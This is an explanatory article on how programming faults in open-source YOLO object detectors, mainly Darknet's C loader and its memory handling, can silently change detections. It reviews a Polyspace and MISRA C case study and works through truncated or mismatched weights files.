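# Run-time faults in open-source object detection software and how they change what a neural network detects

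## The parts of an object detector as a computer program

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "dog" and a confidence score. Most detectors now use a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of such detectors with several open-source implementations.

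An object detector combines a neural network with ordinary software that reads files, allocates memory, decodes images and filters results, and this software contains programming mistakes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that such mistakes can affect the accuracy and function of the learned algorithm. Their project included a case study of YOLO's C code.

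### Darknet, PyTorch and OpenCV

Joseph Redmon first released YOLO in Darknet, a program for training and running neural networks. It is written in C and CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its graphics processors. In *Stéphane's Darknet/YOLO FAQ*, Stéphane Charette dates Redmon's first commit to November 2013 and advises against using that version, which nobody has maintained for years. Alexey Bochkovskiy's continuation was the popular version from late 2016 to July 2021 and produced YOLOv4. Charette took over in 2023 with sponsorship from the company Hank.ai, and has released Darknet from his own repository since version 5.0 in August 2025. The maintained code has since reached version 6.0, which is covered by Darknet/YOLO's *darknet_image.cpp File Reference*. The project's documentation lists the Redmon and Bochkovskiy repositories as unsupported.

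Other software still contains old Darknet code. A package for ROS, the Robot Operating System, includes a copy from the YOLOv2 period. Debian has also packaged Darknet, and Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices, compiles Darknet's core files into its own build, according to its *darknet YOLO* page. A fix in Charette's version reaches an older copy only if someone ports it.

The Python versions of YOLO are rewrites. The best known come from the company Ultralytics, which released YOLOv5 in 2020, and they run on PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks. PyTorch's users write Python, but its heavy arithmetic runs in C++ and CUDA, so a Python detector still depends on a lot of code that can have memory errors. MegaDetector, a YOLO-based program for finding animals in wildlife-camera pictures, imports PyTorch, its companion torchvision, the array library NumPy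 and OpenCV. Stéphane Charette calls the Python rewrites slower and less precise than Darknet, the competing program he maintains.

OpenCV is a general image-processing library that began at Intel. It was once optional for Darknet, but Darknet has required it since 2023. In 2020, OpenCV could also load and run a Darknet network without the Darknet program.

### One image, from file to boxes

*YOLOv2 region层 Forward 部分 DarkNet 源码分析* (Yuens, 2018), a Chinese-language walk-through, prints the intermediate values as Darknet runs a small network, YOLOv2-tiny, on one 768 by 576 pixel photograph. The ROS copy of Darknet dates from around the same time, and its source files show what the program checks as it runs.

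The user supplies a configuration file, a weights file and an image. In the instructions in *darknet for Debian* (Liu, 2018), the configuration file comes with the package, and the user downloads the weights from Redmon's website. The user alone must make sure that the two files match.

Darknet first reads the configuration file, which is plain text with one section per layer and the layer's settings underneath. The code in ROS's *parser.c* stops if the first section does not describe the network as a whole, or if a convolutional layer (one that slides small grids of weights across its input) follows a layer with no image-shaped output. But it gives a missing setting a default value, and when it finds an unknown layer type, it prints a message and continues reading. Anchors are the template widths and heights from which the network builds its boxes. If the line of anchors were missing, each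 would keep the initial value of 0.5 set in ROS's *region_layer.c*, and the detector would still run but produce boxes of the wrong shape.

Next the program calculates each layer's size from the settings and reserves memory for it. YOLOv2-tiny has sixteen layers, which reduce an input of 416 by 416 pixels in three colours to a grid of 13 by 13 cells with 425 numbers in each, or 71,825 in all. The 425 numbers cover five anchors, each with four coordinates, one score for whether any object is there, and 80 class probabilities. The ROS copy does not check whether the memory allocation succeeded. It does check the final layer's size against the previous layer's output, but it uses an assertion, which programmers can switch off when they build the program for release.

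The program then loads the weights file, which contains a short header followed by a stream of raw numbers. For each layer, the loader reads as many numbers as the configuration file calls for, but it does not check how many it read. Layer 12 of YOLOv2-tiny alone takes about 4.7 million weights. Correct loading depends on the weights file being complete and describing the same network as the configuration file.

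The program decodes the image file into pixels. The ROS package includes a small public-domain decoder, *stb_image.h*, whose header reads "no warranty implied; use at your own risk". According to the comments in Flutter's *stb image* copy, the function returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, when decoding fails, so the calling code has to check for one. The program then resizes the image. In the version that Yuens annotates, Darknet shrinks the photograph to 416 by 312 pixels, keeping its proportions, and pads the remaining 52 rows above and 52 below. The code in ROS's *detector.c* resizes the image directly to the network's dimensions, and Stéphane Charette describes the maintained Darknet as stretching images too. Either method works if the later steps match it.

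The layers run in order. Each computes its activations, the intermediate numbers for the current image, and the next layer reads them. In Darknet's main loop, a layer receives the address of the previous layer's output but not its length, so the sizes fixed at loading time must be correct.

The last 71,825 activations are not yet boxes. For a cell in column i, the code computes the horizontal centre and the width of a box as

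centre = (i + s(t₁)) / 13

width = a · exp(t₂) / 13

where t₁ and t₂ are raw outputs, a is the anchor's width, and s is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Vertical position and height work the same way. The centre therefore stays inside its cell whatever the network produces. The width has no such limit, because the exponential grows very fast.

A grid of 13 × 13 cells with five anchors per cell produces 845 candidate boxes for every picture. Darknet multiplies each box's object score by each class probability and sets the product to zero unless it exceeds the confidence threshold, which is 0.5 by default. A box with an object score of 0.8 and a "dog" probability of 0.6 scores 0.48, so Darknet discards it.

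Several surviving boxes usually cover the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. For each class, the program sorts the boxes by score, takes the highest, and zeroes the score of any lower-scoring box that overlaps it too much. It measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the limit in Yuens's run was 0.45. ROS's *box.c* does not check for a covered area of zero before dividing.

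In Yuens's version, the program also has to convert positions on the padded square back to positions in the photograph. One of the 845 candidates he printed is centred above the top edge of the picture. The user finally sees three labels: dog (82%), car (74%) and bicycle (59%).

### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, following a 2004 taxonomy by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr. A fault is a defect in the code, an error is the wrong internal state the fault produces when that code runs, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside.

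A fault does not always cause an error. When the ROS copy reserves memory for class scores, it reserves enough for 80 addresses instead of 80 numbers. On a 64-bit machine, an address takes eight bytes and each of these numbers takes four, so the program wastes half the space but nothing else goes wrong. If the sizes were reversed, the same mistake would make the program write scores outside the reserved block.

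People notice a crash because the program stops, often with a message. In a silent failure, the program keeps running and reports no error, but its output is wrong. The resizing step can easily cause a silent failure. In the code that Yuens annotates, the call that stretches the image is commented out directly below the call that pads it. If a programmer swapped the two but left the final correction unchanged, the detector would most likely still find the dog. However, a box centred a fifth of the way down the picture would be reported a tenth of the way down, and every box on this photograph would be a third too tall.

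### Memory in C and C++

The heap is the pool of memory from which a program requests blocks while it runs. Darknet stores its weights, activations and boxes there. In C, the programmer must keep track of each block's size and free it exactly once.

An out-of-bounds access reads or writes outside the memory reserved for the data. The ROS copy uses one setting to decide how much memory to reserve for anchors, then fills it from another setting, the list of anchors, without comparing the two. Any extra values would overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

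A use-after-free error occurs when a program frees a block of memory but keeps using its address. The allocator may already have reassigned the block to other data. If so, a read returns that unrelated data, and a write corrupts it.

In a memory leak, the program never frees blocks of memory it has finished using. The class scores for one image in the ROS copy take up about 540 kilobytes, so a detector that never freed them would use up eight gigabytes in a little over eight minutes at 30 frames a second. A leak does not change any detection until memory runs out.

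A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing controls the order in which they do so. For example, one thread might be copying in a new video frame while another feeds the old one to the network, which would then process the top of one frame and the bottom of another. Because races depend on timing, they may not recur when someone looks for them.

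Undefined behaviour is a wider category that covers any operation for which the C or C++ language guarantees no particular result. It includes all of the above faults except the leak. A subtler case occurs in the ROS copy's code for reading one layer type, which measures the length of a piece of text before testing whether the text exists. Measuring missing text is undefined, so the compiler may assume the text exists and delete the test.

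### Numbers in 32 bits

Darknet stores each weight and activation as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and 23 give a fraction. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

with the 23 bits read as a fraction between 0 and 1. The number 0.5 has an exponent field of 126 and a fraction of zero. If its lowest fraction bit flips, the value changes by about 0.00000006. If the top exponent bit flips, 0.5 becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Both are single-bit errors.

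When all eight exponent bits are ones, the pattern represents infinity if the fraction is zero and NaN ("not a number") otherwise. Infinity results when a calculation exceeds the largest ordinary value, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In the box formula above, a raw output of around 90 is enough to make a width infinite. NaN results from invalid operations such as zero divided by zero, and arithmetic on a NaN nearly always gives another NaN. Any test of whether a NaN is greater than, less than or equal to something is false, even whether it equals itself. The ROS copy defines a function that uses this last property to detect NaN, but nothing else in that source file calls it.

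### Why the effects are hard to trace

Layer 12 has 4.7 million weights, and no single weight has a purpose that an engineer can read. An engineer looking at a wrong weight therefore cannot tell that it is wrong, or predict whether it will have no effect or a large one. In a payroll program, by contrast, an accountant can trace wrong pay on a payslip back to a wrong tax rate.

The steps after the network make the evidence of an error even less clear. On Yuens's photograph, an error that lowered the dog's score by twelve points, to 70%, would leave its box in the output, but one that took ten points off the bicycle's 59% would put it below the threshold. The bicycle would then be missing from the output, just as if the network had never learned to detect it.

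## What static analysis of the YOLO C code found

Static analysis means examining code for faults without running it. Bloomfield and colleagues tried it on YOLO's C code to learn whether existing tools for safety-critical software would work on the software around a neural network. The experiment was a small part of a project called TIGARS. Adelard, the consultancy that led it, says on its *TIGARS* page that the project looked for gaps in the assurance of early autonomous systems, meaning the evidence and argument that they are safe enough to use.

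The researchers chose YOLO because anyone can read its source code, and because two of the project's partners, Nagoya University and the Japanese company Witz, had built it into an early prototype of a golf buggy's speed control.

### The golf buggy

In a companion note on testing, Bloomfield and colleagues write that the buggy used YOLO to identify people and vehicles, and a stereo camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR) to measure distances. The controller set the speed according to what was ahead and how far away it was. If a vehicle came within the safety distance, the buggy was supposed to stop.

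The team ran the buggy on rollers in a test room, facing a panel with a printed picture of a car. YOLO often labelled the whole panel "bed", and it mistook a piece of test equipment for a fridge. The team thought the most likely cause of the "bed" label was the large blank white space around the printed car, which differed from the surroundings in YOLO's training images. YOLO had often detected "car" as well, with a lower confidence score, so they suggested either changing the panel or removing "bed" from the possible outputs. They did not trace any of the problems in these tests to a fault in the C code.

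### The code and the tool

The analysis covered the main program, which loads a configuration file and a weights file and applies them to an image. It also covered the libraries for training, image handling and matrix arithmetic. The description fits Darknet, but the paper gives no repository or version and cites only an article about YOLOv3 for the software. The researchers included the training code because a fault there could affect the weights, even though a working detector does not normally run it. They added Nvidia's code for graphics processors and some third-party code for reading a webcam to look for conflicts between threads.

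Their tool was Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial product for C and C++. MathWorks' *Get Started with Polyspace Bug Finder* now lists more than 350 types of defect that it checks for, including buffer overflows, divisions by zero and conflicts between threads. The tool uses abstract interpretation, which tracks sets of possible values through the code instead of actual ones. For example, if a loop counter runs from 0 to 80 and indexes an array whose entries are numbered 0 to 79, the last pass reads outside the array. The tool can detect this without processing any images.

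MathWorks also sells a stricter tool, Polyspace Code Prover, which according to the company marks each operation as proven free of run-time errors, proven to fail, unreachable or unproven. Bug Finder gives no such proof, so a line of YOLO's code without a warning may still contain a fault, and someone has to check each warning to see whether the fault can occur in practice.

### Errors while the program runs

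Polyspace reported file operations that an attacker could hijack to reach system files, and buffer-handling weaknesses that would let data overwrite memory. Bloomfield and colleagues class these as known security vulnerabilities and do not discuss how they would affect a detection. The overwriting matters more for detections because Darknet keeps its weights and activations on the heap alongside its other data. Whether any of the reported buffers could reach a weight depends on where those buffers are, which Bloomfield and colleagues do not report.

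The tool also found memory leaks and files that the program opens but never closes. According to the paper, these could lead to unpredictable behaviour, crashes and corrupted data. Running out of memory would explain the crashes. Corrupted data would need a second fault, in which the program ignores a failed request for memory and carries on. The ROS copy of Darknet has that fault, but it would then usually try to write to a null address, and on most computers the operating system would stop the program.

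Polyspace reported many calls to free(), the C function that returns a block of memory to the heap, where the program does not check that the call is valid. This finding has the most direct bearing on detections. According to the paper, "incorrect (but potentially plausible) weights" could end up in the network. Such an error could go unnoticed, because a wrong weight of ordinary size gives nobody a reason to check it.

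The paper does not explain how an unchecked call to free() would lead to a wrong weight. A use-after-free error could in principle provide a route, but an unchecked call is not necessarily a fault. C has no standard way to check whether an address still belongs to a live block, so correct C programs also call free() without checking. Passing it a null pointer is harmless by definition. The paper does not identify a call that frees the wrong block or frees the right one too early. Showing that the weights were at risk would require such a call, and evidence that other data could reach the weights as a result.

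Finally, Polyspace found possible divisions by zero in the training code, including in the calculation of the cost, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The authors expect crashes if a system trains while in use. Dividing a whole number by zero usually does crash a program on a desktop processor, but costs are floating-point numbers, and dividing one of those by zero normally produces infinity or NaN and lets the program continue. Training could then finish with damaged weights. The authors nearly make this point at the end of the case study, where they call for more work on mathematical bugs in training that might have affected the finished network. For a buggy that uses ready-made weights, any such damage would have happened before anyone installed the detector.

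### MISRA C and the two rules

Polyspace can also check code against MISRA C, a set of guidelines that restrict programmers to a safer subset of C. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*, trace the guidelines to the car industry, which needed a restricted language for vehicle software. The first edition appeared in 1998, and other safety-critical industries have since adopted MISRA C. The version in the paper has 175 guidelines. Sixteen are mandatory, so a project claiming compliance may never break them. It may break a "required" guideline if it justifies the exception in writing, and "advisory" guidelines are recommendations.

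Bloomfield and colleagues assessed only the mandatory guidelines, and their summary lists violations of two, Rules 21.17 and 21.18.

Rule 21.17 prohibits calls to C's standard text-handling functions from accessing memory beyond the bounds of the objects passed to them. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 21.17* gives the example of copying the words "Too long to fit" into an array sized for the word "Short". The array has room for six bytes, counting the zero that marks the end of the text, but the copy needs sixteen, so the last ten overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

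Bloomfield and colleagues write that a corrupted or invalid configuration file could trigger undefined behaviour through these violations, and that YOLO might crash or fail to start. The link to the configuration file is reasonable, since the program has to parse it from plain text. The behaviour would also be undefined under the C standard's *7.21.1 String function conventions*. But if the surplus bytes overwrote another setting, the detector might instead start normally and run with the wrong value.

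Rule 21.18 limits the number of bytes that a program can tell the text and memory functions in the same library to copy or compare. According to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 21.18*, this number must be positive and no greater than the size of the smallest object involved. For example, a program breaks the rule if it compares six bytes of two arrays and one of them holds only five.

According to the paper, violations of this rule could lead to memory leaks, but that does not follow from the rule. A length that is too large makes the program read or write outside a block, but it does not stop the program from freeing the block later. Leaks come under a different rule, 22.1, which Bagnara and colleagues class as a run-time issue, whereas they class both 21.17 and 21.18 as misuse of the language, its tools or its library. The paper may have confused the two rules, although 22.1 is only "required"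 and so was outside its assessment. Either way, the paper understates the problem, because an out-of-bounds write, unlike a leak, can change a number immediately.

Khlaaf and Ryan repeat the case study, including this explanation, almost word for word in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance for engineers on the University of York's website. Both worked on the original study, so the guidance does not confirm the findings independently.

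Another mandatory MISRA rule, 22.2, forbids a program from freeing memory that it has not allocated. The paper's summary lists no violation of this rule. This suggests that Polyspace had not proved any of the calls to free() invalid, although the summary could have left such a result out.

Polyspace probably missed some violations of Rule 21.18. According to MathWorks, the tool reports nothing when it cannot determine the sizes of the memory blocks involved. Darknet calculates the size of each layer from the configuration file at run time, so static analysis often cannot determine a block's size. The violations Polyspace did report are therefore more likely to involve small, fixed-size arrays than the large blocks that hold weights and activations.

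The analysis also left out some guidelines that matter a great deal for a detector, because it covered only the mandatory ones. Directive 4.14 requires a program to check the validity of values from outside. Bagnara and colleagues point out that an unchecked value may be used as an array index, a divisor, a loop limit or the amount of memory to reserve. A configuration file can supply all of these. The ROS copy of Darknet would violate this directive because it does not check how many weights it has read.

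Directive 4.12 prohibits dynamic memory allocation (requesting memory while the program runs), which Darknet depends on. Because the directive is "required" and not mandatory, a project could keep Darknet's design, but it would have to explain in writing why memory will not run out and why the time needed to allocate it is acceptable. Bagnara and colleagues describe one way to make this easier, taken from a coding standard for military aircraft. A program can reserve all its memory at start-up, so that no allocation can fail once the system is operating.

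### The webcam buffer

Bloomfield and colleagues report one possible thread conflict, in which two threads access the same image buffer at once while the program processes and displays live webcam pictures. The code is part of a demonstration, but to explore the consequences of the conflict, they assumed that a car might use it to show the operator what the detector has found.

They reason that if the displayed picture is corrupted, the operator may lose confidence in the detector and take over the driving. If the corrupted picture goes into the network, the detector could miss objects, misclassify them or report objects that do not exist. They consider this second case more serious, but add that the harm may depend on the same failure repeating before the vehicle acts on it.

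Bloomfield and colleagues found in the test room that a single brake instruction forced the golf buggy to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The false alarms they saw came from inconsistent distance measurements. They proposed that the buggy should react only after several brake signals in a row. Without that change, one corrupted frame in which the software detected a nearby car that wasn't there could have been enough to stop the buggy.

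A copy of the webcam demonstration in ROS shows how such a conflict might arise. The program starts the thread that detects objects, displays or saves a picture, and then waits for the thread that fetches new frames. Display and detection therefore overlap by design, which is safe only if each works on its own copy of the frame. Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify the lines that Polyspace reported, so the conflict they describe may be elsewhere.

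### From a warning to a wrong detection

Bloomfield and colleagues give no line numbers in the case study, and they describe the number of warnings only in phrases such as "a large number". Another team could run Polyspace on a version of Darknet but could not tell whether it had found the same faults. Bloomfield and colleagues did not trigger any fault, so they had no changed weight or box to report.

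Bloomfield and colleagues rely on two earlier studies of robots as evidence that such faults spread. They cite an exploratory study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017), on whether simulation can reveal navigation bugs, for the claim that machine-learning software is open to traditional threats. In the other study, *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues fed abnormal values to 17 robotic systems and software libraries over five years and found hundreds of bugs. One robot sped up indefinitely after its speed became NaN. Bloomfield and colleagues present this as an error that affected a machine-learning model, but the fault was in an ordinary comparison between the robot's speed and its limit. Khlaaf and Ryan attribute the same incident to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, which makes it harder for readers of the York guidance to check.

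The paper's remaining argument is about why errors are harder to trace in a neural network than in a conventional program. It argues that one undefined value may or may not matter, depending on how sensitive the network is to it. An overflow or underflow could also cause some operations to multiply by zero, with effects on classification that are hard to predict. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how often a fault would change a detection. The paper's recommendations go further and state that "it has been demonstrated" that implementation problems may affect the accuracy of the algorithm, but the case study does not demonstrate this.

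They called the study preliminary and planned to follow it with a structured walkthrough of the code to identify which key functions in training and classification the bugs affect. The walkthrough would have supplied much of the missing information, but no results from it appear to have been published, and Khlaaf and Ryan's version of the case study does not mention the plan.

The paper makes a stronger case for the more modest claim that existing tools are useful here. Finding suspicious code in YOLO with Polyspace required no special knowledge of neural networks, because the code around the network is ordinary C. Engineers can therefore start with tools they already have. The paper says that a clean result would not be enough to justify using YOLO in a safety-critical system, which would also require evidence that its training was appropriate.

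They also argue that the repairs would make the software more robust without affecting its deployed function. This is plausible for most of the findings. A check that rejects an oversized setting does nothing when the setting is valid, and closing a file after reading it does not change what the program has read. But correcting the cost calculation in the training code could produce different weights the next time someone trains the network. A repair could also change the detections if the program had been using a corrupted value. They report no before-and-after test, such as running the same images through both versions and comparing the boxes.

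Until someone makes the repairs, the researchers suggest that a system using YOLO should monitor whether YOLO is still running and, if possible, switch to a safe state when it stops. This would deal with a crash or a failed start, but it wouldn't catch the plausible yet incorrect weights they warn about, since a detector with those weights would keep running.

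## How wrong or incomplete weights load without an error

A damaged or mismatched weights file can put plausible but wrong numbers into a network without any memory error. Darknet's original loader easily allows this because the file contains almost nothing the program could check.

### The file format and the loader

In the ROS copy of the loader, a weights file starts with four 4-byte integers. The first three are the version number (major, minor and revision), and the fourth is the number of images processed in training. The rest of the file is 32-bit numbers, with no layer names, shapes, total length or checksum.

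The loader divides up these numbers by following the configuration file layer by layer. For a typical convolutional layer it reads five blocks: biases, scales, means, variances and weights. The first four blocks have one number for each filter, the set of weights that produces one channel of the layer's output. They belong to batch normalization, a step that keeps activations within a steady range. A function in ROS's *convolutional_layer.c* that merges this step into the weights amounts to

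output = scale × (x − mean) / √(variance + 0.00001) + bias

where x is the filter's raw result, and the mean and variance are running averages from training. A real variance is never negative, so the square root always exists when the file loads correctly.

Darknet reads each block with fread, a C function that copies numbers from a file into memory and returns how many it copied. If the file runs out, fread copies what is there and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. The ROS copy never checks the returned number or whether any data remain at the end. A missing file stops the program, but if the file is empty, the program continues with every layer keeping the values it had before loading and the version number set to whatever happened to be in memory.

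This loader uses the version number only to decide whether to transpose the weights of fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. It transposes them if the major or minor number is above 1,000. Transposing swaps the rows and columns of the grid of weights, so a wrong header value could scramble such a layer without changing the number of weights. The first YOLO network had fully connected layers, but YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 do not, so the old loader's transposition has no effect on them.

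OpenCV's reader is stricter and rejects any file whose header calls for transposition. A student building an autonomous vehicle ran into this error with YOLOv3 files from Redmon's website and described it on OpenCV's forum, in *readNetFromDarkNet Throwing Exception*. Nobody in the thread found the cause. A proper YOLOv3 file has version numbers too small to trigger the error, so the file was probably damaged or wasn't a YOLOv3 weights file. For example, if a browser had saved a web page under that name, OpenCV would have read the page's first four characters as an integer of over a billion. The original Darknet would have loaded the text as weights without an error.

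### A file that ends too early

The YOLOv2-tiny weights file is 44,948,600 bytes long, with a 20-byte header in the newer format followed by 11,237,145 numbers. If a download stops after 40 million bytes, a loader that handles the header correctly but ignores short reads can open the truncated file without reporting an error.

The first 9,999,995 numbers load correctly. They fill every layer through layer 12 and most of layer 13, which has 512 filters of 9,216 weights each. Of these filters, 401 are complete, one is partly filled, and 110 keep their initial weights. No numbers load into layer 14, which produces the network's raw output.

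The initial values are suitable for the start of training. Darknet sets biases to 0, scales to 1, and running means and variances to 0. It draws each weight at random between −r and r, where

r = √(2 / number of weights per filter)

Layer 14 has 512 weights per filter, so its weights lie between −0.0625 and 0.0625, and its raw outputs would usually be close to zero. The logistic function turns a raw output of zero into an object score of 0.5, and each of the 80 classes gets a probability of about 0.0125. The product of the object score and a class probability is about 0.006, far below the default confidence threshold. The detector would most likely report no objects in any picture, which is also the correct result for an empty scene.

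A shorter file could have the opposite effect and make the detector report hundreds of confident boxes with arbitrary classes. If the download stopped at 25 million bytes, all of layer 13 would keep its initial values, including its variances of zero. The layer would then divide its results by √0.00001, which multiplies them by about 316. The raw outputs of layer 14 could reach the tens or hundreds, where the logistic function gives almost exactly 0 or 1 and one class takes nearly all the probability. In a deeper network, the factor compounds from layer to layer, and the values would exceed the largest 32-bit number after about twenty unread layers in a row.

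None of these numbers is NaN when the file has just loaded. A check for invalid weights would pass in both examples.

### A header four bytes longer than expected

The saving code in the ROS copy writes version 0.1.0 and a 4-byte image counter. From version 0.2 of the format, Darknet writes an 8-byte counter, so the header grows from 16 bytes to 20. Darknet/YOLO's *darknet_version.h File Reference* gives the current version as 0.2.5 and tells developers to change the version numbers only when the format changes. A loader can use these numbers to choose the right counter size. The ROS copy reads them but always treats the counter as four bytes long.

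If it opened a newer file, it would take the first half of the counter as the whole counter and the second half as the first bias. That half is zero unless the network has seen more than about 4.3 billion images, and four zero bytes are also the floating-point number zero. Every later value then lands one place too far along. The first layer of YOLOv3 has 32 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which makes 864 weights and 992 numbers in all:

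| Place in memory | Value it receives |
|---|---|
| Bias 1 | 0, from the image counter |
| Biases 2–32 | Biases 1–31 |
| Scale 1 | Bias 32 |
| Scales 2–32 | Scales 1–31 |
| Mean 1 | Scale 32 |
| Means 2–32 | Means 1–31 |
| Variance 1 | Mean 32 |
| Variances 2–32 | Variances 1–31 |
| Weight 1 | Variance 32 |
| Weights 2–864 | Weights 1–863 |
| Bias 1 of the next layer | Weight 864 |

Each filter in the layer now has its neighbour's bias, and each 3 × 3 pattern of weights has shifted by one position. But the layer still contains 991 of its original 992 numbers, so its averages and ranges barely change, and an engineer who plotted the weights would probably see nothing unusual.

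Whether the result stays finite depends on the mean that is read as the first variance. A mean of 0.3 would pass as an ordinary variance, but −0.3 would make the program take the square root of a negative number. The filter's whole output channel would then be NaN, and the next layer uses that channel to compute every one of its own.

The same thing can happen in every layer with batch normalization. If means were equally likely to be positive or negative, a network with eight such layers, like YOLOv2-tiny, would avoid NaN about 1 time in 256. YOLOv3, which has 72, would almost never avoid it. A plausible result is therefore possible mainly in networks that are shallow or have no batch normalization.

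The ROS copy's saving function could also shift the numbers in the file by less than the length of one number. It opens the new file in text mode, which makes no difference on Linux, but on Windows, C adds an extra byte before every byte whose value is 10. Every later number would then combine bytes from two neighbouring numbers and could take almost any value.

### A one-class configuration with 80-class weights

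People often adapt YOLO to find one kind of object. In YOLOv3, the number of filters in each of the three output layers must be three anchors times the sum of four coordinates, one object score and the number of classes, which gives 255 filters for 80 classes and 18 for one. In *Cannot load image "-dont_show" despite patch of images*, Leprechault (2020) posted a log from a one-class ant detector because of a different problem. The log shows an output layer with 18 filters, then "Done!" after the weights are loaded. The ROS copy has a similar message after the last read, but it is commented out. If enabled, it would appear whether or not the reads had succeeded.

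If the user changes the configuration to one class but supplies the 80-class weights file, everything before the first output layer loads correctly, including all the layers that extract features from the picture. The first output layer has 1,024 inputs. The file holds 261,375 numbers for this layer (255 × 1,024 weights and 255 biases), but the program reads only 18,450 (18 × 1,024 weights and 18 biases).

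The program loads the first 18 biases correctly but reads the other 237 as weights, so the numbers that follow also end up in the wrong places. The coarsest of YOLOv3's three output grids, which handles the largest objects, therefore produces finite but scrambled results. It might produce a few strange boxes or none at all, and a user could easily blame either on poor training.

The next layer with weights has 256 filters, and all its values come from the 242,925 numbers that the program had not yet read from the old output layer. Its 256 "variances" are weights from that layer's 19th filter, which scored the class "bench" in the usual 80-class list. Trained weights of this kind include positive and negative values, so some of these variances are almost certain to be negative. The resulting NaN values reach the two finer output grids, because both depend on this layer. After the last read,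 425,415 numbers remain unused in the file.

Other settings can displace the weights even if the network's shape stays the same. If someone trains with Adam, a method that keeps two running averages for every weight, the ROS copy saves those averages after each convolutional layer's weights. Removing the Adam setting before using the detector would make the program read the first layer's averages as the second layer's biases, scales, means and variances. Another setting, "dontload", makes the loader skip a layer without skipping its numbers in the file. This is harmless for the last layer, but skipping an earlier one displaces every layer after it, unless the file was made without the skipped layer.

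### Checks on length

By version 4, released in 2025, the maintained version of Darknet checked each read by comparing the number of items fread returned with the number requested. If they differed, the program stopped and displayed a message that the file was probably corrupt or belonged to another configuration.

This check catches the truncated download. It misses an old-style reader opening a file with the longer header, and a one-class configuration loading 80-class weights, because in both cases the file contains more numbers than the program reads. It would catch the reverse mistakes, such as loading one-class weights with an 80-class configuration, because the file would run out.

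Darkflow, which reimplements Darknet on Google's TensorFlow library, catches all three by comparing the expected length with the size of the whole file. In *Assertion error*, ramarajan09 (2017) reported that Darkflow had stopped because it "over-read" the standard YOLO file. Its maintainer, thtrieu, explained that the program had reached the end of the file with a layer still to read, and added that the official YOLO site did not seem to keep its files reliably.

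The same thread contains examples of the other two mismatches. One user had trained a network in Darknet and copied its configuration across unchanged, but the weights file was four bytes too long. Another user suggested making Darkflow start reading the weights at byte 20 instead of byte 16, which worked for several people. A third user had switched to one class but kept weights for 20, and the file was 389,500 bytes too long. Those bytes hold 97,375 numbers, which is 95 filters with 1,024 weights and one bias each. YOLOv2 needs one filter per class for each of its five anchors, so removing 19 classes removes 95 filters. maliifat (2018) reported a larger gap in *expect 202355760 bytes, found 203934260*, which fits a change from 80 classes to three.

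Many users treated the check as an obstacle. In *AssertionError*, another Darkflow thread, one person wrote of the move to byte 20, "I don't understand why, but it works!!!" Another advised adding the difference between the expected and actual sizes to the starting point. This is correct when the difference is four bytes, but with the one-class configuration it would satisfy the check by skipping the first 97,375 numbers in the file, and the program would load almost every layer wrongly.

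A TensorFlow version of YOLOv4 checks that no data remains in the weights file after the last layer is loaded. Lightrun's *transfer learning broken using weights from google drive*, a copy of the original discussion, describes a user who wanted to retrain the network and disabled this check after it failed. Training then started, but every measure of its error was NaN. Weights loaded into the wrong places would explain this, but the maintainer later said he had changed one of the network's activation functions to fix the NaN problem, so the cause is unclear. Another participant found a safer workaround, which was to load the file into the 80-class network it belongs to and then copy layers into the new network until one no longer fits.

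Nvidia's DeepStream, a toolkit for analysing video, prints a total after loading weights, and a user in *Weights Mismatch with saved model* noticed that the configuration did not match the weights file. Newer software has still made mistakes in reading the Darknet weights format. Mertens (2024) submitted a correction to lightnet, a Python library, in *Fixed wrong loading of weights for Darknet YoLoV3 weights*, almost six years after YOLOv3 appeared.

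### Partial weights

When Darknet began reading weights files more strictly, this caused a problem for people who train their own detectors. They often start from a file such as yolov4.conv.137, which contains only the first 137 layers of YOLOv4. These layers already extract useful features, and the remaining layers need to learn the new classes anyway. The old loader worked well for this because it filled the layers it could and left the others at their random initial values, as it would with a broken download.

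A user of version 4 filed a bug report describing two ways this no longer worked. With the file's original name, training ran, but Darknet silently ignored the weights. Adding ".weights" to the name had worked in an earlier version, but now the new check stopped the program. The user commented out the line that raised the fatal error and left only the warning, but doubted that this was a proper fix.

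The complaint was reasonable, since it is normal to start training from a partial file. But the change also removes the protection for anyone who uses the same build for detection, where a short file is nearly always a mistake. An operator might miss a warning among the start-up messages, and the detector would keep running.

Darknet already has a way to separate the two uses. The ROS copy's loading function takes a limit on the number of layers to read, although ordinary loading always sets it to the whole network. Darknet/YOLO's *weights.cpp File Reference*, for version 5, still lists this limit, and its functions for individual layers, which used to return nothing, now return a count. If the limit were set to 137 layers for training and to the whole network for detection, the program could stop with an error in either case whenever a file ended too early. Users who supply a partial file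 would have to specify how many layers it contains, but that number is already in the file's name.

### Formats that store names and shapes

Newer formats avoid much of this trouble by including a description of the weights. A PyTorch state dictionary stores each array of weights with its shape and a name, such as the layer's. A Safetensors file begins with a list of each array's name, number type, shape and position. ONNX, a format for moving networks between programs, stores the weights with a description of the layers, so it needs no separate configuration file.

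| Check or format | Truncated file | Longer header | One-class configuration with 80-class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Darknet loader | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| Check on each read | Stops | Loads | Loads |
| Comparison with file size | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| PyTorch state dictionary | Stops | Cannot arise | Stops |
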